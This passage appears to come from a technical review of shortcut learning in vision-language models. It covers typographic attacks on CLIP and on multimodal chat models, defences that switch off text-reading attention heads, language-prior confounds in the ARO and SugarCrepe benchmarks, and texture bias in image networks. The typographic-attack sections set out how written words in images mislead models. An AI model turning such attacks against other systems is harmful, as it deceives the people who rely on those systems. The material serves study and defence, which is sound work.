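Text in the images did little harm unless the captions repeated it, in which case the model learned almost nothing about objects. The type of image may explain some of that loss, because the experiment didn't control for it, and a dataset whose captions fully repeat the text in the images probably has more covers and slides than photographs of animals or tools. Still, one would expect these results from InfoNCE when an image and its caption share little besides the words written in both.

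Developers can weaken this shortcut a good deal, without giving up the contrastive loss, by training on images that contain no text. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 107 million pairs with no detected text in the image, and its similarity between pictures of words and the words themselves was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on about four times as many images. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from another collection reached only 45.9%, though the 107 million pairs had also been filtered for image quality and caption match. Models trained without text do lose some ability to read, which isn't always a shortcut. When the same researchers pretrained BLIP, which can also write captions, on images with text, its score for captioning pictures that contain writing rose from 53.7 to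 92.1, but its score on ordinary photographs fell from 115.6 to 108.9.

### How much depends on the size of the dataset

The choice of training data also affects how well the attack works. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten ViT-B/16 image encoders, each trained on a different dataset, and their accuracy with the handwriting visible ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. OpenAI's model with the same architecture scored 39.7%. But the ten models weren't all trained for the same length of time, and a model with less training may resist the attack only because it hasn't learned to read.

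There is good evidence that this happens. Several ViT-B/32 models that saw only about 128 million training examples scored roughly 90% whether the writing was visible or not. A model of the same design that saw about 13 billion examples recognized objects better when the writing was hidden, scoring 98.9%, but its score fell to 79.3% when the writing was visible.

Training length explains only a small part of the range for ViT-B/16, though. Seven of the ten models saw about a billion examples each, and those seven alone ranged from 71.2% to 91.8%. The model at 71.2% was trained on data filtered by CLIP score. A model trained on the same pool without a filter reached 88.7%, which is 17.6 points higher. A larger architecture, ViT-L/14, shows nearly the same gap after about 13 billion examples, with 74.7% for unfiltered data and 57.6% for filtered data. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding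 that the same kind of filter favoured parrot captions in LAION-2B.

More training seems to worsen results when the selection method stays the same. One method scored 80.1% at a billion examples and 68.4% at 13 billion, but its pool of images also grew, so the comparison can't separate the effects of quantity and variety.

The effect of changing the form of the contrastive loss is less certain. Westerhoff and colleagues report that models using SigLIP's loss averaged 75.8%, compared with 69.0% for CLIP models trained on the same data. These averages come from two pairs of models, and the gap was one point for the smaller pair and more than twelve for the larger. That is too inconsistent to attribute to the loss.

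### The attention heads that carry the text

Hufe and colleagues looked for where in the network written words start to affect the answer. They pasted misleading class names onto ImageNet photographs and trained two linear classifiers on each layer's output, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose sharply and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

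CLIP's image encoder is a transformer with one vector for each patch of the image and an extra vector, the class token, which becomes the summary of the whole image. Attention heads move information between these vectors. Hufe and colleagues scored each head by the share of its attention that went to patches containing text, using 10,000 photographs with words added along the bottom edge. A few heads in the second half of the network scored far above the rest.

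They then switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by deleting what each head adds to the class token. If switching a head off didn't help against the attack, they turned it back on. They stopped once accuracy on normal pictures had dropped by a percentage point or ten heads in a row hadn't helped, and never removed more than about a tenth of the heads.

Switching off these heads raised accuracy on pictures with pasted words by 17 to 22 points across five CLIP models. One of the larger models went from 54.1% to 75.3%, recovering most of the lost accuracy, since it scored 83.4% on similar pictures without pasted words. On a separate set of photographs with handwritten notes, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures fell by less than one point. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, written labels had cut accuracy by up to 22 points,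 and switching off the heads restored up to 19.

To test causation further, they left the heads on and varied how much each one attended to the image patches. The more the heads attended to the patches, the stronger the attack became.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without labelled examples. They report that suppressing the heads improves performance under attack by up to 46.9%, with at most 1% lost on ordinary pictures. One version switches off a head only when its output is stronger than it usually is for pictures without text, so the model is otherwise almost unchanged.

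Both methods suggest that CLIP still represents the object during the attack. The heads add information about the written word to a summary that already describes the object, and the added information then outweighs that description.

### Recognizing a word and linking it to a thing

Being able to recognize written words is not enough to make a model vulnerable. Suppose, as a simplification, that the image vector for the clock and its note is a sum

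$$u = a\,o_{\text{clock}} + b\,w_{\text{taxi}},$$

where $o_{\text{clock}}$ represents the pictured object, $w_{\text{taxi}}$ represents the written word, and $a$ and $b$ are their strengths. If $t_{\text{clock}}$ and $t_{\text{taxi}}$ are the text vectors for the two labels, the model answers "taxi" when

$$b\,w_{\text{taxi}}\cdot(t_{\text{taxi}}-t_{\text{clock}}) \;>\; a\,o_{\text{clock}}\cdot(t_{\text{clock}}-t_{\text{taxi}}).$$

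A model could tell the written word "taxi" from every other word and still have a vector $w_{\text{taxi}}$ that is unrelated to either label. The left side is then about zero, and the attack fails no matter how large $b$ is. The attack succeeds only if $w_{\text{taxi}}$ points toward the same label as an actual taxi does.

CLIP's training creates this link. When a caption contains "taxi", InfoNCE pulls the image vector toward the caption's vector, whether the picture shows a taxi or a sign with the word on it. The vectors for both kinds of picture move toward the same text vector, and so toward each other. In these terms, a bigger note increases $b$, and switching off the text-reading heads reduces it.

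Other objectives can also produce encoders that recognize words. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and settings. DINO uses no captions and learns to give matching outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of one picture. The two encoders scored almost the same on ImageNet, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. Liu and colleagues then connected each encoder to a language model and tested it with questions about pictures. CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0% on questions that require reading text in the image, while on general questions they scored 46.2% and 46.0%, respectively.

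The contrastive encoder was moderately better at reading. The images can't explain the difference, but the captions might. CLIP was trained on ten million texts that DINO wasn't, so this experiment compares an objective with captions to one without them. Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's did not improve the average score across all the questions.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of training images affects performance on charts, documents and other pictures with text. Two-billion-parameter encoders trained on two billion web images scored 36.1 with CLIP and 26.8 with DINO. DINO scored 33.2 when trained only on the images that contained text, about half of the collection. It scored 40.4, higher than CLIP, when trained only on charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. Each DINO model saw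 the same number of examples, with images repeated when the selection was small.

This shows that an encoder can learn to read quite well without captions. The objective may still matter, because Fan and colleagues didn't train a CLIP model on the selected images, and it might have improved as well. They also found that the masked autoencoder (MAE) did better than DINO on these tasks at every size they compared, but worse on other kinds of question. A plausible reason for its advantage is that restoring the pixels of a half-hidden word requires getting its letter shapes right.

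In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) directly tested whether encoders connect a written word with the thing it names, which the findings above don't show. They used CLIP, DINO and MAE encoders of about a billion parameters each, trained on similar web images. They made pictures of class names, such as the word "horse" in various fonts and sizes, and paired them with photographs of those classes. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier on the photographs and tested it on the pictures of words, then did the reverse. High accuracy would mean that the written word "horse" and a photograph of a horse have similar vectors.

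All three encoders could tell photographs apart and written words apart. Only CLIP could match photographs to written words, and only in roughly the last tenth of its layers. DINO and MAE stayed close to chance in every layer. To check that CLIP wasn't just responding to similar spelling, Karki and colleagues compared each correct name with a word one letter away, such as "horse" and "house". CLIP's last layers favoured the correct name for the photograph, while DINO and MAE hardly distinguished the two.

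At this size, the image-only objectives taught encoders to recognize words but not to link them to objects. That link begins to appear with more scale. A DINO model with seven billion parameters, trained on eight billion images, showed it clearly in its last layers. Increasing only the number of parameters, from 300 million to two billion, made little difference, and training on text-rich images helped modestly.

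Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found that a model trained only on images can link written class names to photographs of those classes about as strongly as CLIP does. They placed each of 200 class names on 96 photographs, averaged the change in the encoder's output, and compared the direction of that change with the direction for photographs of the class. To remove the effect of adding a textured patch, they subtracted the output for the same picture with the letters scrambled. The average similarity between word and class was 0.237 in CLIP and 0.234 in DINOv3-H, a recent image-only model. It was near zero in the older DINOv2 models, the MAE models and a billion-parameter DINO model.

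Gjølbye and colleagues don't know why DINOv3 learned this. Its training images come mostly from public Instagram posts, where a picture of a tiger might well have "tiger" written on it. DINO's objective could teach the model to link the word to the animal, because one crop of the picture may contain the word and another the animal, and the model is trained to give both crops matching outputs. If that is right, text inside the pictures plays the role in image-only training that parrot captions play in CLIP's. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since the larger DINOv3-7B reached only 0.120.

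There is less evidence on the attack itself. DINO has no text encoder, so running the SCAM test on it requires adding a classifier first. Gjølbye and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and Ma in which the meaning of words laid over a picture didn't affect DINOv2's predictions. The inequality predicts this result for an encoder that hasn't linked words to things. The same test on DINOv3 would be more informative, because the inequality suggests DINOv3-H should be vulnerable.

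Caption matching is therefore an efficient way to create the weakness, but not the only way. An objective makes a link between a word and an object easy to learn, and the data determine how often learning that link helps the model.

### Multimodal chat models

A chat model that accepts pictures usually consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that connects them. Many developers have used CLIP or a closely related model as the encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues gave such chat models the same photographs and asked what entity each one showed, with the object's name and the written word as the choices. The table lists some of the results and includes the CLIP encoder that all the LLaVA models use.

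| Model | Writing hidden | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP encoder on its own | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
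| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The smaller chat models lost about 40 points or more, which Westerhoff and colleagues attribute to the models' encoders. The largest model in each of the two open families did much better. LLaVA's improvement can't be due to a better encoder, because all three sizes use the same one. The encoder's output must still have contained the information that the picture showed a clock, and the 34-billion-parameter model was better at using it. That model was also better at reading text in pictures, so it didn't resist the attack by failing to read the note.

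Larger models are not reliably more resistant, however. LLaVA did not improve between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Gemma got worse between 4 and 12 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, below the largest LLaVA, which has 34 billion. That LLaVA also uses a language model from a different family than the two smaller ones, so its advantage may come from better training as much as from size. A warning in the prompt not to be fooled by typographic attacks made almost no difference.

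Westerhoff and colleagues found no sign that a sturdier CLIP encoder protects a chat model from text written in images, which suggests that chat models don't simply inherit the weakness from their encoders. They built a version of LLaVA 1.5 around a CLIP encoder that loses 25 points under attack on its own, instead of 65. The new chat model fell from 89.7% to 45.5% when the writing was visible, while the original fell slightly less, from 97.2% to 54.7%. They used a single small language model and didn't tune the training settings for the new encoder, which may be why the new chat model did worse even without the attack.

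One likely reason is that LLaVA doesn't rely on CLIP's single summary vector. As Hufe and colleagues point out, it also receives vectors for individual patches, so the written word can reach the language model through those. This would also limit their defence, which only keeps the text out of the class token. But patch vectors can also preserve the fact that the word is on a note beside the clock, which a single summary vector may blur. A capable language model can use that information to answer correctly. The weakness in chat models therefore comes partly from the encoder and partly from the language model's failure to separate what a picture shows from what is written in it.

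The newest chat models in these tests date from 2025. GPT-4o's loss of under three points suggests that a simple note beside an object was already a weak attack on the best systems by then. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4o to tell whether the encoder, the language model or later training accounts for the small loss.

None of these studies runs a typographic attack on both a captioning encoder and a contrastive encoder trained on the same data. Tschannen and colleagues' captioner scored higher than its contrastive counterpart on questions about text in images, so it probably reads at least as well, but that result doesn't show whether it confuses written words with objects. Parrot captions also reward reading under a captioning loss, because a word printed in the image helps predict the same word in the caption. However, a captioner could learn to write "taxi" for both a sign and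 a car while representing the two differently in its patch vectors. The SCAM photographs could be used to test for this confusion directly, by comparing the probabilities the captioner assigns to the object's name and the written word as captions.

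## Word order: captioning models against contrastive models

A contrastive model can match images to captions very well without distinguishing "the horse eats the grass" from "the grass eats the horse", which contains the same words. InfoNCE penalizes a model only when a wrong caption in the batch scores close to the right one. If the reversed sentence is in the batch, an encoder that ignores word order gives both captions the same score, and its loss on that image can't fall below $\ln 2$. If the reversed sentence isn't there, the words "horse", "eats" and "grass" are usually enough to pick out the picture, and the loss can approach zero. So if a fraction $q$ of images have a reordered copy of their caption in the batch, ignoring word order adds only about $q \ln 2$ to the average loss. In a batch of captions drawn at random from the web, $q$ must be close to zero, so word order produces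 almost no gradient, much like the features that planted numbers suppressed.

A captioning loss includes a term for the word at each position. If a captioner had learned which words to use but not their order, it would have to split its prediction between "horse" and "grass" after the opening "the", which would raise the loss on that token by up to 0.69. But a captioner can learn a good deal about order from text alone, because people often write about horses eating grass and hardly ever about the reverse. It may therefore assign a higher probability to the right sentence because of what the picture shows, or only because of its language prior.

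### The ARO benchmark

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. The relation test has 23,937 cases, each with a photograph, a true caption such as "the horse is eating the grass" and the same caption with the two nouns swapped. The attribution test has 28,748 cases that swap adjectives instead, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. Guessing scores 50% on both. In the two order tests, based on captions from COCO and Flickr30k, the model must pick the original caption over four shuffled versions of it, so guessing scores 20%.

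OpenAI's CLIP scored 62% on attribution, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. BLIP, a model trained with contrastive, matching and captioning losses, reached 88% on attribution but only 56% on verbs. In one example, it assigned a probability of 81% to "the grass is eating the horse".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words of every caption in ordinary retrieval tests. Most models lost little accuracy, and the same was true when the researchers cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. Since contrastive training is a retrieval task, they concluded that ignoring word order is a shortcut the objective allows. A controlled comparison is needed to show that the objective causes models to take this shortcut.

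### Captioning and contrastive training on the same data

Tschannen and colleagues ran such a comparison on a billion image-text pairs from English-language websites, showing each of their closely matched models nine billion examples. One captioner, Cap, always uses teacher forcing. The other, CapPa, is the version that withholds the earlier tokens in three quarters of its examples, a method called parallel prediction. The decoder then receives the same mask symbol at every text position:

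$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{parallel}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x).$$

The text input is now identical for every caption, so the decoder can only use the image to predict the words. A decoder that ignored the image could at best guess the most common token at each position. The decoder also has to put each token in the right position, so an unordered list of the picture's contents isn't enough. Masking only some of the tokens did not improve the image encoder, presumably because the visible words still helped the decoder predict the masked ones.

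On the ARO tests, a captioner computes the probability of each candidate caption given the image and picks the most probable one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Guessing | Retrained CLIP | Cap | CapPa | Decoder that never sees the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO order | 20 | 37.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Flickr30k order | 20 | 45.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Relation | 50 | 39.7 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 86.2 |
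| Attribution | 50 | 53.2 | 88.9 | 85.7 | 83.7 |

Cap beats the contrastive model by 62 points on COCO order, but Tschannen and colleagues also trained a captioner with no image input, and it scored 98.7% (last column). Without images, that captioner is just a language model for web captions. Adding the image raises the score by 0.3 points on COCO order, 0.4 on relations and about 5 on attribution. ARO's wrong captions are so odd that a model can reject nearly all of them as bad English or unlikely events. CapPa's extra training on the image doesn't help here either, as one would expect if the images hardly matter.

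The contrastive model can't benefit from the language prior in the same way. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals showed that the ideal InfoNCE score measures how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance, so a caption doesn't score higher just for being common. ARO therefore compares models that can use the language prior with one whose objective tends to remove it.

(The contrastive model doesn't ignore word order completely. If it did, it would score about 50% on relations, so 39.7% means that it registers the order and tends to prefer the wrong one. Tschannen and colleagues don't explain why.)

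The same flaw makes one proposed remedy look better than it is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with shuffled captions added to each batch as negatives, which raises $q$ directly. The fine-tuned model, NegCLIP, scored 86.0% on COCO order, up from 47.3%. Much of that gain could have come from learning to reject garbled captions regardless of the image.

### SugarCrepe and its remaining language shortcut

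In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in benchmarks other than ARO. They used two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar, and chose the caption with the higher rating. This did better than the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. The wrong captions in these benchmarks came from mechanical rules, which produced phrases like "Empty zebras".

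The researchers built SugarCrepe to exclude the language prior. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible, and people removed any that still described the picture. For each remaining example, the researchers computed how much higher each of two text-only models rated the true caption than the wrong one. They placed the examples on a grid by these two differences and discarded some until every cell held as many examples as the cell opposite it. Afterwards, neither model rated the true captions higher overall.

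SugarCrepe has 7,512 examples. In 3,846 of them the wrong caption replaces an object, attribute or relation, and in 2,754 it adds something that isn't in the image. The other 912, which come closest to testing word order, swap two items, so that a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant becomes an elephant behind a fence looking at a woman.

Tschannen and colleagues also reported a large lead for captioning on SugarCrepe, and called it strong evidence that captioning teaches abilities that contrastive training does not. They didn't report a score for their blind decoder because they believed a blind model would do no better than chance. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, tested this by training a similar captioning decoder on 1.28 billion captions from another web collection, without images. Its scores are in the last column.

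| Wrong caption | Retrained CLIP | Cap | CapPa | Decoder trained on text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces something | 82.0 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 67.7 |
| Swaps two things | 63.2 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 76.0 |
| Adds something | 81.9 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.2 |

The text-only decoder scores far above the 50% expected from guessing. It nearly matches the captioners on additions, so they provide almost no evidence of whether a captioner uses the image. On swaps, it beats the retrained CLIP by 13 points but trails Cap by 8. The image helps most with replacements, but most of these change which things or qualities the caption mentions, and a model can detect that without using word order. When the replaced item is an object, the contrastive model scores slightly higher than Cap, at 94.1% against 91.1%.

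The balancing failed because it made the true captions hard to identify only for the two models used for balancing. The grammar model averaged 52.7% across SugarCrepe, close to chance, but two other models from the same family scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and a general language model reached 79.5%. People wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so another model can find other differences between them. One difference is length, since every extra token lowers a caption's total probability. The language model LLaMA 2 identified over 90% of the additions by picking the caption with the higher total. When Udandarao and colleagues divided by length, its accuracy fell to 51.6% for added attributes and 16.3% for added objects.

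An example from Tschannen and colleagues shows how strongly wording affects a captioner's score. Their larger CapPa model preferred a wrong caption that mentioned a "decorated toilet" to a true one that described a stuffed animal "sitting on the toliet". Correcting the spelling raised the true caption's log-probability from -62.1 to -36.8, well above the wrong caption's -49.8. They reasonably use the misspelling to excuse the model's error, but that one misspelling made the caption about $10^{11}$ times less likely for the same picture.

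NegCLIP's improvement over the CLIP model it started from is also smaller on SugarCrepe. It scores 75.3% on swaps, compared with about 63% for CLIP. This 13-point gain, compared with 39 points on COCO order, only brings NegCLIP level with the text-only decoder.

### Subtracting the language prior

Bayes' rule splits a captioner's score for text $t$ and image $i$ into two parts:

$$\log P(t\mid i) = \log P(t) + \log\frac{P(i\mid t)}{P(i)}.$$

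The first part is the language prior, and the second is what the image contributes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, remove some or all of the prior by scoring captions with

$$\log P(t\mid i) - \alpha\log P(t).$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary score, and with $\alpha=1$ only the image's contribution remains. To estimate $P(t)$, they give the captioner random-noise images and average the probabilities it assigns to the caption. This needs no retraining and measures the tested model's own prior rather than another language model's.

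In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen, but "people are cooking in a kitchen" is the more likely sentence. Subtracting the prior helps in such cases. On ARO, where the wrong captions are implausible, the prior is what makes the ordinary score so accurate, so subtracting it removes that advantage. Subtracting the whole prior also tends to overrate rare captions, so they tune the fraction subtracted, $\alpha$, on held-out examples. The method consistently improved results on Flickr30k retrieval and on Winoground, a small benchmark with hand-written captions. They applied it mainly to models like BLIP that were trained with several objectives, so these results don't compare captioning with contrastive training.

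For that comparison, $\alpha=1$ is the natural choice, because an ideal InfoNCE score also measures the image's contribution. Tschannen and colleagues reported no such scores for their matched models. Another solution is to use two images and two captions, as Winoground does, and require the model to match both correctly. A text-only model picks the same caption for both images, so it always gets one of them wrong. Udandarao and colleagues recommend such tests.

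Splitting a model's preference into a prior and separate pieces of evidence also works reasonably well for newer models. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models questions for which a text passage and an image supported different answers. They measured each model's preference between the two answers with no evidence, with each source alone and with both, and then fitted

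$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's, $\pi_0$ is the prior, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the passage and the image, and the $\beta$s are weights. On held-out combinations of blurred images and garbled passages, the fit explained 80 to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. With both weights fixed at one, it explained only 48 to 72%, so the models don't weight evidence as an ideal reasoner would. The experiment supports treating the prior and the image's evidence as terms that add up, although it doesn't compare objectives and a passage in the prompt isn't a language prior.

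On that basis, one can roughly estimate how well Cap would do on SugarCrepe's swaps without its prior. Suppose the prior and the image supply independent, normally distributed evidence, and Cap weights both correctly. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a given accuracy, then

$$z_{\text{total}}^2 = z_{\text{prior}}^2 + z_{\text{image}}^2.$$

Cap's 84.0% corresponds to $z=0.99$ and the text-only decoder's 76.0% to $z=0.71$. This leaves $z=0.70$ for the image, or about 76% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for the contrastive model. The text-only score would have to be about 82.5% for the image's contribution to fall to the contrastive model's level. The estimate is crude, because the text-only decoder was trained on different data and the misspelled toilet example suggests that captioners don't weight their prior correctly. Captioning probably has a real advantage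 on swaps, but it is likely smaller than the reported 21 points.

### What the image encoder learned and what the decoder adds

A model's score on these tests depends on how it processes text as well as on its image encoder. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, found that CLIP-style models lose much of the word order before they compare the text with an image. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from the text encoder's single output vector. Their 18,100 test captions included unlikely ones such as "a crab lifting a rhino", which are hard to guess from common language patterns alone. On average, the reconstruction was exactly right 34% of the time where word order mattered little, as in "a cat and a dog", and 15.8% of the time where it mattered more.

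A single vector can hold word order. Kamath and colleagues trained an encoder to preserve captions, and 92.9% of them could be recovered exactly. The figure was 13.2% for the smaller CLIP model and 28.6% for NegCLIP, which has the same architecture. What the text encoder keeps therefore depends on its training, as the argument about $q$ predicts. But a low ARO score doesn't show that CLIP's image encoder fails to encode who is eating whom, because that information may be missing from the text vector instead.

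Tschannen and colleagues tested the image encoders separately by freezing each one and training a new decoder of the same design on top. The encoders differed much less in these tests than the full models had on ARO. The clearest gap was on OCR-VQA, which asks questions about text in images. Both captioning encoders scored 62.2%, and the contrastive encoder scored 56.5%. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about pictures, CapPa's encoder scored 68.3% and the contrastive encoder 66.7%. On GQA, whose questions often involve attributes and relations, the scores were 55.7% and 54.8%, a difference within the noise.

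Among the larger encoders, the captioning model clearly did better on GQA, scoring 58.3% against the contrastive model's 55.3%. This is the best evidence from these experiments that captioning makes the image encoder itself better at representing relations, though GQA doesn't test word order directly. At the smaller size, OpenAI's released CLIP scored 57.5%, above CapPa, so the training data can matter as much as the objective.

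A new decoder may also suit the captioning encoders better, since they were trained with one. When Tschannen and colleagues used T5, an existing language model, and trained only the connections to it, CapPa's lead on OCR-VQA grew to 57.8% against 50.2%. CapPa's advantage was smaller with GPT-2, which they tested only on writing captions, than with T5 or a new decoder. With a linear classifier, the contrastive encoder does better, scoring 80.2% on ImageNet to the captioning encoder's 78.3%, but most of that gap closes if the classifier can learn which parts of the image to attend to.

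The gap between a captioning model and a contrastive model can disappear when both get new text encoders. CapPa classified ImageNet pictures by scoring class names with its own decoder and reached 52.7%, compared with 64.1% for the contrastive model. Tschannen and colleagues then froze both image encoders and trained new text encoders to match them, and the scores rose to 70.2% and 70.0%. CapPa's original deficit therefore came mostly from how it scored the names. The language prior may be part of the cause here too, because some class names are much more common in captions than others.

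BLIP shows the same pattern within a single model. Lin and colleagues found that its caption-writing part was more accurate on word order than the parts trained to match images with text. The objective seems to have a real but modest effect on the image encoder, and much of the gap on ARO and SugarCrepe comes from the text half.

### Masked captions, sounds and chest X-rays

Of three more recent studies that compare captioning with contrastive training on matched data, only one tests word order. In *Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning*, Feng, Wei and Owens (2025) hid a random share of each caption's tokens, between half and all of them, and trained a captioner to restore them from the image and the visible words. Hiding fewer would let the model fill the gaps from neighbouring words, as masked language models do. This captioner scored 78.5% on swaps and 98.4% on COCO order,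 compared with 76.9% and 97.7% for an ordinary captioner and 61.3% and 27.2% for a contrastive model.

Feng and colleagues take this as evidence of strong compositional ability, but they report no text-only baseline. Their captioners' scores on swaps are close to the 76.0% that Udandarao and colleagues got without images, so the language prior could account for most of them. The scoring method also matters. The masked captioner's COCO order score fell from 98.4% to 89.0% when its caption probabilities were estimated by random sampling instead of by filling in the most confident position first.

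Their results on ordinary image classification are more informative about the encoders. When the models were trained on short web captions, a linear classifier on the smallest contrastive encoder averaged 71.7% across five datasets, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary captioner. With ten million longer, machine-written captions, the captioner led 76.3% to 69.7%. A captioner has to predict every word of the extra detail, so this reversal would be expected if InfoNCE gives little reward for that detail.

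The audio study, *Revisiting Audio-language Pretraining for Learning General-purpose Audio Representation* (Tseng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), measures only performance and includes no test in which a shortcut and the intended feature would give different answers. The researchers trained both kinds of model on 10.7 million captions of speech, music and other sounds, using parallel prediction for part of the captioner's training. Contrastive encoders did better with a linear classifier, for example scoring 46.7% against 33.4% at identifying speakers, though the gap narrowed substantially with a more flexible classifier. The two kinds of encoder did about equally well on questions about sounds when connected to a language model. Captioning improved slightly faster with more data, but the researchers estimate that it would need hundreds of millions of captions to catch up on the linear tests.

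*Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) compared nine objectives on 100,000 chest X-ray studies, using the same image encoder for each. It too measured only performance. When the objectives used whole images and reports, captioning produced a better encoder for generating reports, while contrastive training produced a slightly better one for classifying diseases. When the objectives linked regions of the image to phrases, contrastive training did better on most tasks, including locating abnormalities. So which of the two works better depends on what the model has to match or describe.

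The X-ray study's closest thing to a shortcut test was having the models generate reports for two collections they had not trained on. On a measure of clinical content, whole-image captioning led whole-image contrastive training by 0.9 points on the original collection, and by 2.5 and 1.9 points on the new ones. The larger lead on the new collections could mean the captioning encoder relied less on features peculiar to the original hospital. But the new collections also differ in their patients and in how doctors write reports, and Musinguzi and colleagues did not test a decoder without images. Radiology reports repeat many stock phrases, so such a decoder might score quite well.

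## Texture and shape in image models

Image models can take shortcuts even when they train without captions. An elephant has a distinctive outline and skin, and either is usually enough to identify it in ordinary photographs. A network that uses only the skin will do well on a standard test set but fail on a line drawing or a bronze statue. Relying on texture is therefore a shortcut, though a milder one than relying on a number planted in the image, because elephant skin is real evidence of an elephant.

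The usual way to find out which feature a network uses is a cue-conflict test that Robert Geirhos and others introduced in 2019. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The test has 1,280 images in 16 categories, which combine 160 source pictures for shape with 48 for texture, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. If a network names the shape's category for $n_s$ images and the texture's category for $n_t$, then

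$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Shape bias is measured on images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. It is the percentage of shape answers among the answers that name either the shape or the texture, and researchers call a network texture-biased if it scores below 50%. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a standard ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. It named the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. People mostly choose the shape.

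Convolutional networks can learn shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained two of them, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures of large letters built from small copies of another letter, and both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Even after ordinary ImageNet training, the inner layers contained much information about shape. A linear classifier on those layers identified the shape in conflict images with 77.9% accuracy for AlexNet and 66.2% for ResNet-50, compared with about 6% for guessing. The networks made little use of this information when classifying the images.

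### The first comparisons across objectives

ImageNet's labels might push networks toward texture. The dataset includes many dog breeds with similar shapes, so a network needs fur and markings to tell them apart. Hermann and colleagues tested this idea by comparing networks trained on labels with networks pretrained on four other objectives: rotation prediction, Exemplar, BigBiGAN and SimCLR. Exemplar pulls together altered copies of the same picture, made by random cropping and often by removing the colour. BigBiGAN trains an image generator and an encoder against a third network that tries to tell their outputs apart. SimCLR is the contrastive method in which Chen and colleagues planted random bits. Hermann and colleagues then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels, so every network learned its answers from labels. They ran BigBiGAN and SimCLR only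 on ResNet-50.

| Objective | Shape bias, AlexNet | Shape bias, ResNet-50 | Named the shape, ResNet-50 | Named the texture, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 29.8% | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| Rotation prediction | 47.0% | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| Exemplar | 29.9% | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% |
| BigBiGAN | – | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% |
| SimCLR | – | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% |
| Class labels with SimCLR's augmentation | – | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% |

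Every network classified images by texture more often than by shape, so pretraining on labels can't be the whole cause of texture bias. Rotation prediction still gave a higher shape bias than labels on both architectures, perhaps because a texture such as fur looks much the same at any angle and so doesn't show which way up a picture is. On ResNet-50, however, nearly all of this increase came from fewer texture classifications rather than more shape classifications. The rotation-trained network was also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, at 44.4% compared with 75.8% for the network trained on labels.

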